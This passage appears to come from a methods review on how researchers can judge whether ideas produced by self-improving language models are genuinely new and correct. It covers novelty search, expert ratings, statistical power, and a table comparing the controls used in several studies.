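Pass@k requires a way to recognise a correct answer, so it doesn't work for open-ended ideas such as theories or research questions. Researchers have to determine whether these ideas are new and good instead.

Searching known text is the easiest way to test for novelty, but paraphrases of old ideas and nonsense can both pass an exact-match search. Comparing meanings catches more paraphrases, though it may also reject a new idea that uses familiar vocabulary. If the training data is secret, researchers can't search it.

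Researchers can estimate how often a combination of skills would have appeared in the training text. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used an estimate that 11% of combinations of uncommon skills would appear in 2 trillion tokens. They counted a skill as uncommon if it occurred at a rate below 5% in RedPajama, an open collection of text. If combinations appear independently, ten times as much text could contain up to 69% of them. A model trained on that much text could therefore beat the 11% threshold by repeating combinations it had read.

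The original model may already have been able to produce an idea that is absent from known text. One way to check is to measure the probability that the original model assigns to the new text. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that its trained model's solutions were improbable under the original model, and treats this as a sign of new capability. But an idea can have thousands of wordings, each improbable, so a low probability may reflect an unusual phrasing rather than an unusual idea.

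Blind expert ratings come closer to measuring what matters. Researchers would mix ideas from all six arms, rewrite them in a common format and have several experts rate each idea without knowing its source. But experts don't know all the published work, and because they disagree with each other, detecting a small improvement takes many ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and combining raises the average by 0.3, researchers need about 400 rated ideas per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. High ratings also don't guarantee that an idea will work in practice.

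Later confirmation is the best evidence that an idea is right. Researchers can record each idea with its date, then test it or wait for others to do so. This is slow, and nobody may ever test an odd but correct idea. Confirmation also doesn't prove that an idea was original, since a prediction that any specialist could have made may come true.

A loop that produces enough hypotheses will get some right by chance. If one in 500 is correct, 10,000 hypotheses will include about 20 successes, which could look impressive without a comparison. The other arms therefore need to produce the same number of hypotheses, and researchers should compare the success rates. They should test a random sample from each arm, because testing only the hypotheses that experts liked would carry the experts' mistakes into the result.

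### Controls in the main studies

None of the main studies ran all six arms. The last column gives the maximum number of attempts per problem that the original model had in a test.

| Study | Comparison used | Help from outside the model | New combinations tested | Original model's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Plain self-training on the same problems | Splits, joining rules, correct starting answers | Yes | 1 |
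| Yuan and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on single functions | Function definitions, exact checks | Yes | 1,024 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Training on single-skill texts | GPT-4's texts and grades | Yes | 3 |
| Kaur and colleagues | Training on single-skill examples | GPT-4-Turbo's examples | No | 1 |
| Pourcel and colleagues | Training on correct programs only | Tasks, exact checks, other models' programs in the pooled version | No | About 12,600, in a search |
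| Strozzi | Original model | Tasks, exact checks | Longer programs | 64 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Equal amount of curated text | None in the unprompted runs | No | 1 |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | Equal amount of ordinary text | None in the self-training runs | No | 1 |
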